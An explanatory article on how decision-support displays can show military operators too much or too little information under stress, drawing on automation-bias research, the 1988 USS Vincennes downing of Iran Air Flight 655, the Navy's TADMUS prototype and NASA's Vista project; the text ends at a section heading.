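# How much AI decision-support displays should show military operators under stress

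## How a decision-support display can show too much or too little

A decision-support display is one or more screens on which software selects, ranks or interprets information for an operator, the person who must make a decision. Armed forces use these displays on ships, in air-defence posts and command centres, and on tablets and phones in the field. For example, a console in a warship's operations room shows nearby aircraft and vessels, and a phone app shows an infantry squad where its own side is. The software may use a few fixed rules or an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Either way, the operator works largely from what the display shows, often while tired or in danger and with only minutes or seconds to decide.

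A crowded decision-support display can make the one item that matters hard to find among hundreds that do not. Showing fewer items reduces the crowding but tends to leave out ones that matter, and the operator may then have no sign that anything is missing. The problem of how much to show drew wide military attention after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### One report on its way to the screen

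Suppose an air-defence crew is guarding an airfield. A friendly transport helicopter is returning early up a valley, outside the usual corridor for returning aircraft, and the transponder that identifies it electronically has failed. The pilot radios this to a ground station. Meanwhile, the crew's radar detects something flying low and slowly toward the runway. The combat system opens a track, a record of one detected object's position, course and identity, and lists the identity as "unknown". The operator has ninety seconds to decide whether to fire. The pilot's report would identify the helicopter as friendly if it reached her.

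The radar return enters the system automatically, but a clerk at the ground station has to type in the report. The database must then match the report to the right track, which takes some work when the report gives the name of a valley and the track gives coordinates. Next, a filter limits how many items reach the operator's screen. It may allow only messages from certain senders, or only aircraft within fifty kilometres. The software then ranks the remaining items by giving each a priority, such as "urgent" or "routine", and setting the order in which they appear, perhaps newest first.

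Timing is a separate setting. A message can appear at once, at the next refresh, or when the operator is less busy. In *A Proposed Methodology to Assess Cognitive Overload*, Patton and Rubinstein (2023) suggest the third option for US soldiers' phones. The software would postpone a headquarters request for a routine situation report if it arrived around the same time as a more urgent message, such as news of trouble with a partner force.

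The last setting is form. The pilot's report may reach the screen in full, as a one-line summary, as a sound, or as a coloured symbol. Form largely determines salience, which is how strongly an item draws the eye. Eisma, Borst and colleagues found both benefits and drawbacks to salience in *Augmented Visual Feedback* (2020). They showed 24 engineering students still pictures of two aircraft on converging courses and gave them ten seconds to judge whether the two would collide. For one group, a diagram around one of the aircraft marked a no-go zone in red. That group caught 93% of the conflicts and responded in 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 79% and 4.6 seconds for the group without the diagram. But it spent only 13% of its viewing time on the second aircraft, about half as much as the other group. This did little harm because the diagram was always right, but if it had been wrong,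 much of the evidence would have been at the second aircraft.

Each of these settings has a default. An operator with ninety seconds is unlikely to search through menus to change them, so she will usually get the defaults.

### Five ways to lose the report

Display omission means that a relevant item does not reach the operator. Its five forms leave her in rather different situations.

| Kind of display omission | What happens to the pilot's report | What the operator has to go on |
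|---|---|---|
| Left off the screen | The filter blocks messages from that ground station | Nothing, unless she opens the filter settings |
| Buried on a secondary screen | It sits two menus down, in a log of routine messages | A log she could open, if it occurred to her and she had time |
| Shown too late | It appears after two minutes, at the next refresh | Nothing before she must decide |
| Reduced to a label or summary | The track changes to "possible friend", without the route or the failed transponder | A hint, without the reasons that would let her weigh it |
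| Never entered | The clerk does not type it in | Nothing on any screen; only a call to the ground station would turn it up |

No change to the display will recover a report that nobody entered. The reduced report may be the hardest to spot, because the screen shows something about the helicopter and the operator can easily assume that is all there is.

An omission error is a person's failure to act because an automated aid did not prompt them. It can happen even when every relevant fact is in plain view. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events that needed a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events but that the gauges were always right.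 The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, though the gauges and map showed all six to every student. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students without it missed 0.18.

Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, or its silence, without enough checking. The aid's wrong recommendations caused even more errors than its silences. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Overconfidence in the aid does not explain the result, because on average the students guessed that it caught about 81% of events when it actually caught 94%. Yet they did better overall than the students without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. These were undergraduates on an artificial task, so the rates are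 a poor guide to how a trained crew would perform. It is still plausible that an aid would raise a crew's average performance but lower it on the few occasions when the aid fails, which would make the aid hard to reject.

In the helicopter case, where to look for a fault depends on whether the report reached the screen. If it did, and the operator overlooked it because no alert sounded, she made an omission error, and training or a different alert might help. If the filter blocked the report, she did not make an omission error.

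### When there is too much

Information overload occurs when a person receives more information than they can use in the time available, and their decisions get worse as a result. According to *Information Overload in Emergency Medicine Physicians*, a book by Alvin Toffler made the idea widely known in the early 1970s. Under a definition from the 1990s, overload occurs when processing information takes more time than a person has. Researchers still haven't agreed on one wording, but *Dealing with information overload* (Arnold, Goldschmitt and Rigotti, 2023), a review of 87 papers on the workplace, reports that in the scientific definitions, more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. Showing less is therefore not always better, because an operator who is still below that point needs more information.

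Patton and Rubinstein, who work for the US Army, list four causes of overload, taken from an earlier paper by David Kirsh: too much information supplied, too much demanded, constant multitasking and interruption, and working arrangements too poor to reduce the effects of the other three. Demand is the easiest to overlook. If headquarters asks the operator for an aircraft count while the unknown track is closing on the runway, her load increases even though nothing is added to her screen. Patton and Rubinstein expect multitasking and interruption to matter most in army equipment, since switching between tasks makes people slower and less accurate. Their example is the Android Team Awareness Kit, a phone app that gives soldiers maps, messages, video and the positions of friendly units. According to anecdotal accounts, a soldier can become so absorbed in it that a comrade has to steer them around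 obstacles. Patton and Rubinstein propose an experiment to test this but report no results.

People monitoring a complex scene find changes surprisingly hard to detect, and interruptions make this worse, according to St. John, Smallman and Manes in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*. An operator who turns away for twenty seconds to answer the radio may miss an aircraft's change of course if nothing on the screen marks it afterward.

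How a designer should respond to data overload depends on the diagnosis. Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) describe three in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, a study for the US Air Force. If the problem is clutter, the designer removes items, and if it is a workload bottleneck, software takes over some of the work. The third diagnosis, which they favor, is that people struggle to find the significant data when nobody can say in advance which data will be significant. They cite the launch of Apollo 12, when lightning struck the spacecraft and the alarm lights in mission control all came on together. The data had arrived, but controllers could not tell from the panel what had gone wrong. One remembered that "the lights were absolutely no help at all".

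### Workload, awareness and stress

Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that their tasks take up at a given moment. The National Research Council's *Stress and Cognitive Workload* (1997), a chapter in a study of displays for American infantry, expresses it as a ratio:

workload = time required ÷ time available

If the operator needs 120 seconds to read her messages, check the radar and consult her commander but has only 90, the ratio is 1.33 and she will leave something undone. According to the chapter, the formula is crude because skilled people do several things at once, so the times do not simply add up. Operator state monitoring, which estimates workload from sensors or behaviour, is an attempt to improve on it. A very low ratio also causes trouble, because hours in front of an empty screen are themselves a strain, and soldiers can go from that to overload in moments.

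High workload reduces situation awareness. The National Research Council's *Situation Awareness* (1997), from the same study, adopts researcher Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what comes next. The air-defence operator notices a slow, low track. She may or may not understand that an aircraft without a transponder could be a friendly one with a fault. She foresees that it will be over the runway in a minute and a half. A display can fail to support her at any level, and a screen full of accurate positions may help her notice the track without helping her understand what it means.

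Second-hand figures suggest that most errors of situation awareness occur at the first level, perception. *Aviation Error percentages in SA from Endsley* (2019), a blog post quoting Endsley's work, attributes 76% of pilots' errors of situation awareness to problems in perceiving needed information. In 35% of all the errors, the information was there but the pilot did not attend to it. If that is roughly right, putting more on the screen would not have helped in about a third of the cases.

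Cognitive stress is strain on attention, memory and judgement from time pressure, danger, fatigue or competing tasks. Its best-supported effect is that it narrows attention. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that people under stress use fewer of the cues in front of them, and later research has generally confirmed this, according to the National Research Council. More recent findings suggest that attention narrows to whatever is most salient, rather than to the centre of the visual field as researchers first thought. When experimenters made items at the edge of the visual field more salient, they could make attention narrow onto those. A stressed operator therefore keeps track of whatever stands out, wherever it is on the screen, and loses track of the rest, so the choice of what to make salient matters more in an attack than in a quiet exercise. Stress also impairs people's ability to detect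 things less than their ability to choose among them. A soldier near failure may correctly identify an enemy in the distance but miss one much closer.

Stress may also lead people to settle on an explanation before they have looked at all the evidence, though the support for this is thin. *Situation Awareness*, an online digest with the same title as the council's chapter, lists such "premature closure" among the effects of anxiety and fatigue and credits the point to Endsley and colleagues.

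These findings can't determine how much a display should show a particular operator on a particular night. The oldest theory in the field is that performance peaks at a moderate level of arousal. The council dismissed it as untestable because it can explain almost any result afterwards but predicts very little. Most detailed experiments had also applied only one source of stress to one kind of task. A crew in combat faces heat, noise, fear and lack of sleep together, and nobody could work out the combined effect from the separate ones. In 1997 the council advised testing whole systems under field conditions, because theory could not replace those tests.

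### Every remedy removes or demotes something

The usual remedies for overload are filters, secondary screens, postponement and summaries, but each can cause one of the display omissions in the table above. The fifth kind of omission can also begin as a remedy, when someone excuses a busy clerk from typing in routine reports.

An item's importance depends on what else is happening. When a display leaves data out, Woods and colleagues write, "in some contexts, some of what is removed will be the relevant data". They mention a nuclear accident scenario that is difficult because the critical reading is one that usually does not matter. During Apollo 11, a computer alarm could be insignificant or a reason to abandon the moon landing, depending on how often it recurred and what the other indicators showed. A note about a broken transponder is usually a maintenance matter, but in some situations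 it could be important.

Figures from intensive care show why designers filter information anyway. Arnold and colleagues describe a study in which staff used an average of 11 of 51 kinds of information for each newly admitted patient, and four kinds were especially common. A screen with those four at the top would suit nearly everyone, but staff would still have to find about seven more for a typical patient, presumably not the same seven each time. Arnold and colleagues conclude that displays should make the common items prominent and keep the others easy to reach.

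Woods and colleagues argue that operators must already suspect that information matters before they call it up, and that forming this suspicion is the hard part. This is a good reply to designers, who often say that operators can always call up whatever has been demoted on the display. Spreading data over more screens also gives operators more searching to do.

Letting an intelligent program choose what to display shifts the difficulty to the program but doesn't remove it. When engineers in the mid-1980s connected diagnostic programs to live sensor data, the programs tried to follow every change and bogged down until their builders added a layer to pick out the significant ones. This example is dated, since today's AI models can weigh far more context than those programs could. But a model can still rank only the information it receives, so it can't show operators a radio report that a clerk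 never typed in.

People are also poor at noticing when information is missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 Americans online whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. Some read arguments on both sides; others read about half the material, with the arguments for one side only. Those with half the material rated their information just as adequate as the full group rated theirs, and were more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). Support for merging was about 33 points higher than the full group's among people who read only the case for it, and about 32 points lower among people who read only the case against. After some of them read the missing half, their combined support for merging matched the full group's. They could use the missing information once they had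 it, but had not noticed that they lacked it. This was an untimed civilian task, and a trained operator may know in a general way that her picture is partial, but that would not tell her which item to ask for.

*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* reports that alerting people to missing information is an effective correction, though someone has to alert them. A display could do this with a line such as "14 messages hidden". This line would take up a little attention, and it would not include reports that were never entered.

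Woods and colleagues would rather keep the data and organise it better, for instance by showing a reading beside related values or marking where events depart from expectations. Extra marks on a screen can reduce clutter if they group the rest into something a person recognises. They admit that expectations are hard to compute and that the designer's model of the situation may be wrong.

Dimming is a milder kind of demotion, and it did well in at least one naval test. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005), 27 experienced US Navy users monitored a crowded simulated airspace while an algorithm dimmed the aircraft it rated as less threatening. Their responses to threats were 25% timelier than with an undimmed display, and they could spot-check the algorithm's ratings, which they did, because the dimmed aircraft were still visible.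 The method works on objects already on the screen. The helicopter in the invented case is also on the screen, at full brightness and marked "unknown", but without the pilot's report the algorithm would have no basis for dimming it.

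## The USS Vincennes in 1988 and the display the Navy designed afterwards

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Most of the facts that could have saved the airliner were already in the ship's computers, and some were on small screens directly in front of the officers who needed them. In the invented helicopter case, by contrast, the report that mattered never reached the operator's screen.

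Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the inquiry's report, is still the main record of the event. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that joins radar, computers, consoles and missiles. The Aegis tapes recorded the aircraft's position, altitude and transponder replies second by second, along with many operators' button presses, so Fogarty's team could check the crew's memories against the tapes.

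### Seven minutes from take-off to impact

American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war, and that morning Iranian gunboats had fired on the helicopter from the cruiser Vincennes. Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, approached the boats and opened fire about four minutes before the airliner took off.

Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, left Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. Iranian F-14 fighters flew from the same airfield, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The ship's radar detected the Airbus at 47 nautical miles, as it climbed inside a commercial air corridor on a course toward the ship. An operator labeled it "unknown-assumed enemy".

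About three minutes into the flight, the identification supervisor saw a military transponder reply on his console and assumed it came from the aircraft. Iranian F-14s had used that code before, so he announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit. Another operator attached an "F-14" tag to the symbol on the large screen. Captain Will Rogers's adviser on air warfare reported an inbound F-14 to headquarters and said the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. One officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

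At 20 miles Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The aircraft had still not answered any warnings on the distress frequencies. One of the cruiser's two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. When the aircraft was somewhere between 15 and 12 miles away, a console operator called the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending. About 20 to 30 seconds later, Rogers decided to fire. The Airbus had been climbing the whole time, and was at 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship and 13,500 feet when the missile hit.

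### Where the crew had to look

Rogers and his senior officers faced four large screens, each 42 inches square. These showed every track as a symbol on a map, with a line for its course and speed, and an operator could add a tag of up to 24 characters. The screens could not show altitude, so an officer who needed it selected the track ("hooked" it, in the crew's term) and read a small text panel on his own console. The panel listed the track's number, identity, grid position, course, speed, altitude, transponder replies, tracking quality, bearing and range.

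The panel showed altitude as one of about a dozen figures, and gave only its current value. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, a person had to remember an earlier number and compare the two. Rogers seldom used his panel because his operators had more training in reading it, and he kept his own screen and hook on the gunboats.

The false F-14 identification came from a separate device, the remote control indicator, which picked up transponder replies from one chosen distance at a time. That distance did not change as the selected aircraft moved. According to the Department of Defense report, the supervisor selected the Airbus as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the device continued to pick up replies from near the airfield. A military aircraft parked there could have sent the reply, because atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually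 far. The main computer matched replies to tracks correctly, and from take-off to impact it held only the airliner's civil code, 6760. Military aircraft can also send civil codes, so the code was weak evidence that the aircraft was civilian. But the aircraft sent no other code, and the crew acted on the reply from the remote control indicator.

The ship also presented the air corridor and the flight schedule poorly. One large screen showed the 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line, slightly west of its true centre. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centreline, because the airliners he had seen kept to the middle. If the screen had shown the corridor's real width, the Airbus would have appeared well inside it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Naval History and Heritage Command, reports that a sailor checked the crew's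 list of scheduled flights and found no matching flight. The room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

### What the crew remembered

The table compares altitudes on the tapes with those that crew members gave the investigators.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitudes that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
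| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet; 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles (launch) | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet; 7,800 feet |

The figures Rogers heard over the voice circuit were correct until the Airbus was about 15 miles away. After that, the crew's memories agree more with one another than with the tapes, and several people recalled an altitude near 7,800 feet. The Department of Defense investigators could explain one of these recollections. The Airbus passed through 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit it, and an operator had apparently remembered that reading as coming earlier.

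This can't explain what the coordinator called out before the launch. The investigators suggested two ordinary mistakes. He may have called out only the range, which was falling, and his listeners took it for altitude. Or he may have misread his panel and swapped the two numbers. General George Crist, the regional commander who reviewed the findings, thought the coordinator could not have been reading the panel at all, because it would have shown the aircraft climbing steadily.

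Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, though nobody established whether they reached that view independently. One of them announced over a circuit that "the contact" was descending, but didn't give its track number. The main voice circuit was so crowded that the crew had to keep switching to a second one. Under those conditions, someone who made a wrong report could easily hear it repeated and mistake the repetition for confirmation.

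The tapes did not preserve console actions at the positions of Rogers, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer, so nobody can establish what those three had selected in the last minute.

### One track number, two aircraft

Rogers later gave a different explanation for the reports of a descent. Dotterway (1992) describes it, based on interviews with him, in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis.

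Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, was also tracking it and eventually reported it as 4131 over the radio link ships use to share tracks. Aegis identified the two tracks as the same aircraft, adopted 4131 and made 4474 available again, all automatically and without alerting the operators. The destroyer USS Spruance, outside the Gulf, then happened to assign 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet, and a British ship brought that track into the network Vincennes was using. As the airliner approached a range of 20 miles, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, which would have brought up the right aircraft. He got the jet, which was flying at about 459 knots and descending from 12,000 feet.

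The tapes partly support this. In the minute when the airliner reached 20 miles, one operator spent five seconds hooked to track 4474, a jet 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later recalled the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, close to the jet's speed, although the airliner was flying at about 360. The man who remembered 12,000 feet at 25 miles was also much closer to the jet's altitude than to the airliner's. One conjecture that would explain a good deal is that he took the jet's altitude for the airliner's, then read the airliner's true altitude of 10,000 feet and saw what looked like a drop of about 2,000 feet.

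The Department of Defense report does not discuss the jet as a cause. It rules out a mix-up because no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but it does not address the number 4474. Cox, writing thirty years later, treats Rogers's account as fact. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, a sharp critique of the inquiry, does not accept it, because Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the jet's number appeared, so the jet could not have prompted that intention.

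This objection is partly sound, but Rogers did not fire at 20 miles. He waited, and the report of a descent came before he fired. The timing raises a harder problem for the track-number explanation. Track 4474 dropped out of the system forty seconds after the operator hooked it, so by the time the coordinator began calling out a descent, it had probably disappeared or was about to. The confusion could have suggested that the aircraft was diving, but it hardly explains why the coordinator kept saying so with the right track on his console. Rogers himself called the track number only one piece of the puzzle.

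### Stress or the display

The investigators favored stress as the explanation for the false report that the aircraft was descending. They brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator believed the aircraft was an attacking F-14, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. The Department of Defense report concludes that Aegis worked as designed and that Rogers acted prudently on the information he had. When some of the findings leaked, Time ran the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*, a fair summary of how the findings sounded.

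Much of the record fits this. The tapes show correct data at the consoles throughout. The coordinator testified that he used every gap on the circuit to remind the commanders about the aircraft, and by the end he was shouting. The air-warfare adviser had a panel in front of him that showed the altitude rising, but without looking at it he passed on the operators' report that the altitude was falling. He said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them."

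Sides is a rough comparison because it was sharing tracks with Vincennes over the data link but was not in the gun battle. Its captain, David Carlson, noticed that the aircraft was climbing, slow and sending out no radar signals, and judged it no threat. This seems to favour stress as the explanation, though Carlson also had an easier problem because the aircraft was not flying at his ship. He still believed it was an F-14. Even on this calmer ship, Carlson did not learn in time that his own operators had recognised the transponder code of a civil flight. He told a U.S. Naval Institute author that when he heard Rogers meant to shoot, he supposed the better-equipped cruiser "must know something I don't know".

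The case against the display is also strong. Dotterway argues that stress mattered less than the Navy claimed, and that the main failure was confusing two aircraft, a mistake that nothing in the system corrected. Officials who defended the equipment conceded part of this. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the transponder device follow the hooked track. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, visited a mock-up and wrote that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest without looking back and forth between displays. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci promised modified displays and psychological testing of operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

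The most valuable of those changes seems to be a transponder device that followed the aircraft, which would probably have prevented the F-14 report. Crowe doubted that even this would have saved the airliner, because the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have treated it much the same. Displaying altitude on the large screens might not have helped Rogers much, since his screen was showing the gunboats. But several officers could see those screens, and any of them might have challenged a false report without having to look down and do a subtraction. Crowe thought altitude was unlikely to have been decisive, while Crist wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

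According to the U.S. Naval Institute's critique, the main fault came earlier, when Rogers raced toward the gunboats for half an hour and entered Iranian waters. This created much of the time pressure that the inquiry took as given. A better display would not have changed that decision. It could have affected only the last few minutes, when the effects of stress and the display are difficult to separate. The coordinator made a human error, probably made worse by stress. To catch it, other people under the same stress had to find a small number and remember its previous value.

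### A display built around how officers decide

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), sponsored by the Office of Naval Research. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) names two incidents as the programme's starting point, Vincennes and the 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark, whose captain judged an approaching aircraft harmless and lost members of his crew. A display that simply made officers slower to fire would have prevented the Vincennes disaster at the risk of repeating the Stark's, and one that simply made them quicker would have done the reverse.

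The designers of many earlier decision aids assumed that people list the options, score each on several weighted criteria and pick the highest total. Hutchins and colleagues argued that experienced officers almost never do this when a missile may be on the way, because it takes too long. Instead, officers recognise a familiar kind of situation and recall what usually works. When the evidence conflicts, they build a story that accounts for as much of it as possible. The programme set out to design a display around those two habits.

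The display also had to deal with the load on officers' memory. An officer would use about twelve pieces of information, if he had them all, to judge whether one aircraft is a threat, and he may be watching several aircraft. Many of these pieces are ambiguous on their own. Officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 as more of a danger, but plenty of aircraft fly in between. Flight 655 was in that middle range for roughly its last two minutes. Officers could not have identified it from its altitude at any one moment, but a steady climb would at least have been evidence against an attack.

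Before building the prototype, the researchers ran baseline experiments in a laboratory that simulated an Aegis operations room on networked personal computers. They varied how busy and how ambiguous the scenarios were and recorded what each team member did. Most errors were failures to act, in which teams did not take defensive measures in time or did not follow the rules of engagement. Some teams lost track of an important aircraft altogether. A related study of naval air-defence personnel found several standard biases, including a tendency to look for evidence that confirms a first impression.

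### The prototype, module by module

The prototype was for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) describes six modules on one screen. The upper half was for a quick decision about one aircraft, and the lower half held the detailed evidence and a list of every track that needed attention.

The simplest module, the track summary, showed the selected aircraft's bearing, range, course, speed and altitude, with each figure labelled and lined up. It also showed whether the software classified the aircraft as a threat. Officers found the layout much easier to read than the one they were used to. Clear labels were an easy precaution against confusing range with altitude, as the Vincennes coordinator may have done.

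Of the display's features, track history most directly addressed the central failure on Vincennes. It graphed an aircraft's past altitude, speed, course and range, so the user could see at once when any of them changed. The graph also marked the distance from which the aircraft could release a weapon, on a worst-case assumption, and the range of the ship's own missiles. Hutchins and colleagues note that users of the older equipment had to remember earlier values and compare them with the new ones, and that short-term memory gets worse under stress. For Flight 655, the altitude line would have risen from left to right until the missile hit.

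A module called "comparison to normal values" supported recognition by setting the aircraft's data beside typical values for threats and for harmless aircraft. Coloured markers showed whether each of eight measures was a fit, a misfit or unknown. Moving the cursor over a marker brought up details. For radar emissions, these might be the type of radar, the kind of aircraft that carries it and the missile to expect. An officer would otherwise have had to ask the electronic-warfare operator for this, so the module also reduced traffic on the voice circuits, which had been badly overloaded on Vincennes.

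The display's "Basis for assessment" section addressed the problem of officers reaching an early conclusion and not revisiting it. For each possible assessment, it listed the evidence for, the evidence against, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to believe it despite the evidence against it. It also marked missing data as missing. An officer convinced that he was facing an F-14 would have seen, in the same place, that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code. The designers hoped this would also reduce attacks on friendly forces. They had some evidence for the idea from army intelligence analysts, who were less prone to confirm their first impressions when a display explicitly showed the uncertainty about enemy positions.

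The designers addressed the failures to act with a response manager. It drew each required step, such as a radio warning or a radar jamming measure, as a bar on a scale of distance. The ends of the bar marked the earliest and latest points where the step would be effective. A pointer moved along the scale as the aircraft approached, and colours distinguished finished steps from those still to do. The designers thought of it as an assistant that keeps track of what the crew has already done, rather than a checklist for officers to follow.

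The last module listed tracks in order of priority, with the next action for each, its most recent alert and a record of earlier ones. It was meant to help with a problem some teams had had, losing track of one aircraft among many. An officer who disagreed with the ranking could open the basis for assessment to see the reasons. The priorities and alerts came from preset criteria, whereas engineers working on a NASA display tried to calculate how valuable each item was to the decision.

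The designers say the prototype does not filter information. Officers who saw earlier versions had wanted the raw data before deciding to engage, and the prototype let them call it up for any track. The display therefore doesn't withhold data outright, but it can still make a track easy to overlook. A track that the criteria rank too low will appear near the bottom of the list, and a busy officer is unlikely to ask for raw data about an aircraft he has no reason to suspect.

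If the Vincennes had carried these modules, the prototype could have removed two errors about Flight 655, but Rogers would still have faced a hard decision. The altitude graph would have shown a steady climb, not the descent that was wrongly reported. The false military code would probably not have appeared, because the main computer never held it. An Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots, and Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400, so the speed would have fitted either aircraft. None of the American ships picked up the airliner's weather radar, so that marker would have read "unknown". The display would also have correctly listed, as evidence of a threat, that the aircraft came from an airfield that fighters used, was flying toward the ship and was ignoring warnings.

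### The tests with naval officers

The test scenarios resembled the two incidents. An aircraft or boat of uncertain origin approached a ship near a coast and might not answer warnings, while other contacts competed for attention. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) reported that experienced decision makers in baseline tests like these were "not well served" by the equipment of the day. Hutchins and colleagues reported that experienced officers made significantly better decisions with the prototype. The officers liked it but suggested substantial improvements. Some of the benefits surprised the designers, particularly how much officers valued seeing details on the screen that they would normally have had to ask for.

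The result is encouraging but limited. The people who tested the prototype had also designed it. A finding that the whole prototype helps does not show which of its six modules helped, and a navy with money for only two would want that information to choose between them. On the Vincennes evidence, the graph of past altitude looks like the best value, but that judgement rests on one incident.

Data quality is a bigger worry. In the laboratory, the scenario generator fed its data directly into the prototype. At sea, the data would come from sensors and other ships. Vincennes received a reply from the wrong aircraft, a track number changed without notice, and nobody detected the airliner's radar. When a display arranges evidence neatly, operators may trust a bad item more than if someone had shouted it across the room. The track summary's one-word assessment also encourages automation bias.

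The laboratory could impose time pressure, ambiguity and a heavy workload, but nobody there was in danger. A year later the National Research Council called for field tests of infantry displays, and that call applies to the prototype too. In its last two years the programme turned to whole teams and to the combined effect of training and the display. This was sensible because the false report on Vincennes spread by voice between people who each had a correct number in front of them.

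### Alerts in augmented reality

In 2026 a group at Howard University, funded by the Office of Naval Research, used TADMUS as the starting point for an augmented-reality display, which lays digital information over the user's view of the real world. The group's paper, *Design Considerations for Augmented Reality Supported Tactical Decision Making Systems*, by Smarr, Davis and colleagues, concentrates on alerts. An alert in a headset doesn't pull the user's eyes away from the surroundings as a phone alert does, but it can cover what the user should be looking at.

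They propose five tiers of urgency:

| Tier | Where the alert appears | How it looks and sounds | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottom centre of the view | Red, full text, sound | Must acknowledge it |
| 2 | Bottom centre of the view | Grey with a blinking border, less alarming sound | Must acknowledge it |
| 3 | Panel on the right | Yellow, scrolling text, calm sound, timer showing its age | Can expand it |
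| 4 | Panel on the right | Grey, calm sound | Can expand it |
| 5 | Panel on the right | Grey, no sound | Can expand it |

The user can sort the panel by time or by tier, resize it, or collapse it. Smarr and colleagues want routine updates to stay available because an item that needs no action now may still affect a later decision. Colour, position and sound should let the user judge how urgent an alert is before reading it, which is a reasonable approach for people under stress.

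The design is still a proposal. The group plans to evaluate how usable it is and how it affects decisions and cognitive load, but has not yet done so. The table shows some likely problems. Users must acknowledge alerts in two of the tiers, so several such alerts arriving together would add tasks when users are already busy. Collapsing the panel to clear the view also hides three of the five tiers.

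The proposal does not specify how the software would assign alerts to tiers, which is the difficult part in a case like Flight 655. A notice that track 4474 had become track 4131 would look routine, and a designer might well have put it in the silent fifth tier. "Possible COMAIR" belonged in the first tier, but to put it there the system would have had to rank one officer's unconfirmed guess above the F-14 label that everyone else had accepted.

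## NASA's Vista display and a formula for what to show

To rank alerts or tracks, a designer needs some measure of how much each item matters to the decision. One comes from Vista, a civilian project that NASA and the aerospace company Rockwell began in 1991 for the engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines from Houston. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (1995) proposed calculating how much a person's decision would improve if one more item appeared on the screen, and how much the person would lose by taking time to read it. The engineers did not have to decide whether an aircraft was hostile, but like an air-defence crew they had too many readings, little time and choices they could not reverse. Anyone who uses the formula must also write down assumptions that usually stay hidden in a display's settings.

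### The engineers' task

The Shuttle had two large manoeuvring engines, which it fired to enter orbit, change orbit and return to Earth, and three groups of small thrusters for steadying itself and making fine movements. Engineers on the ground watched the pressures, temperatures, propellant quantities and valve positions in all five systems. If something looked wrong while a large engine was firing, they could let it continue, stop it or switch to one of two backup arrangements. Continuing with a faulty engine could destroy the Shuttle, but stopping too early could leave it short of its target speed, so that the crew had to ditch in the ocean or missed a chance to re-enter.

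The old main screen showed figures for all five systems at once, whatever the Shuttle was doing. To see how a reading had changed, an engineer had to request another screen with a large table of numbers. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*, Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues thought this was especially hard on new team members. Changes in altitude were similarly hard to see from the figures on Vincennes.

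The readings could also be wrong. Barry, Horvitz and colleagues report in *Vista Goes Online* that an experienced engineer could diagnose most engine faults fairly easily while the sensors worked. Diagnosis was hard when an earlier failure had knocked out many of the main sensors and the engineer had to reason from the remaining data.

### What Vista put on the screen

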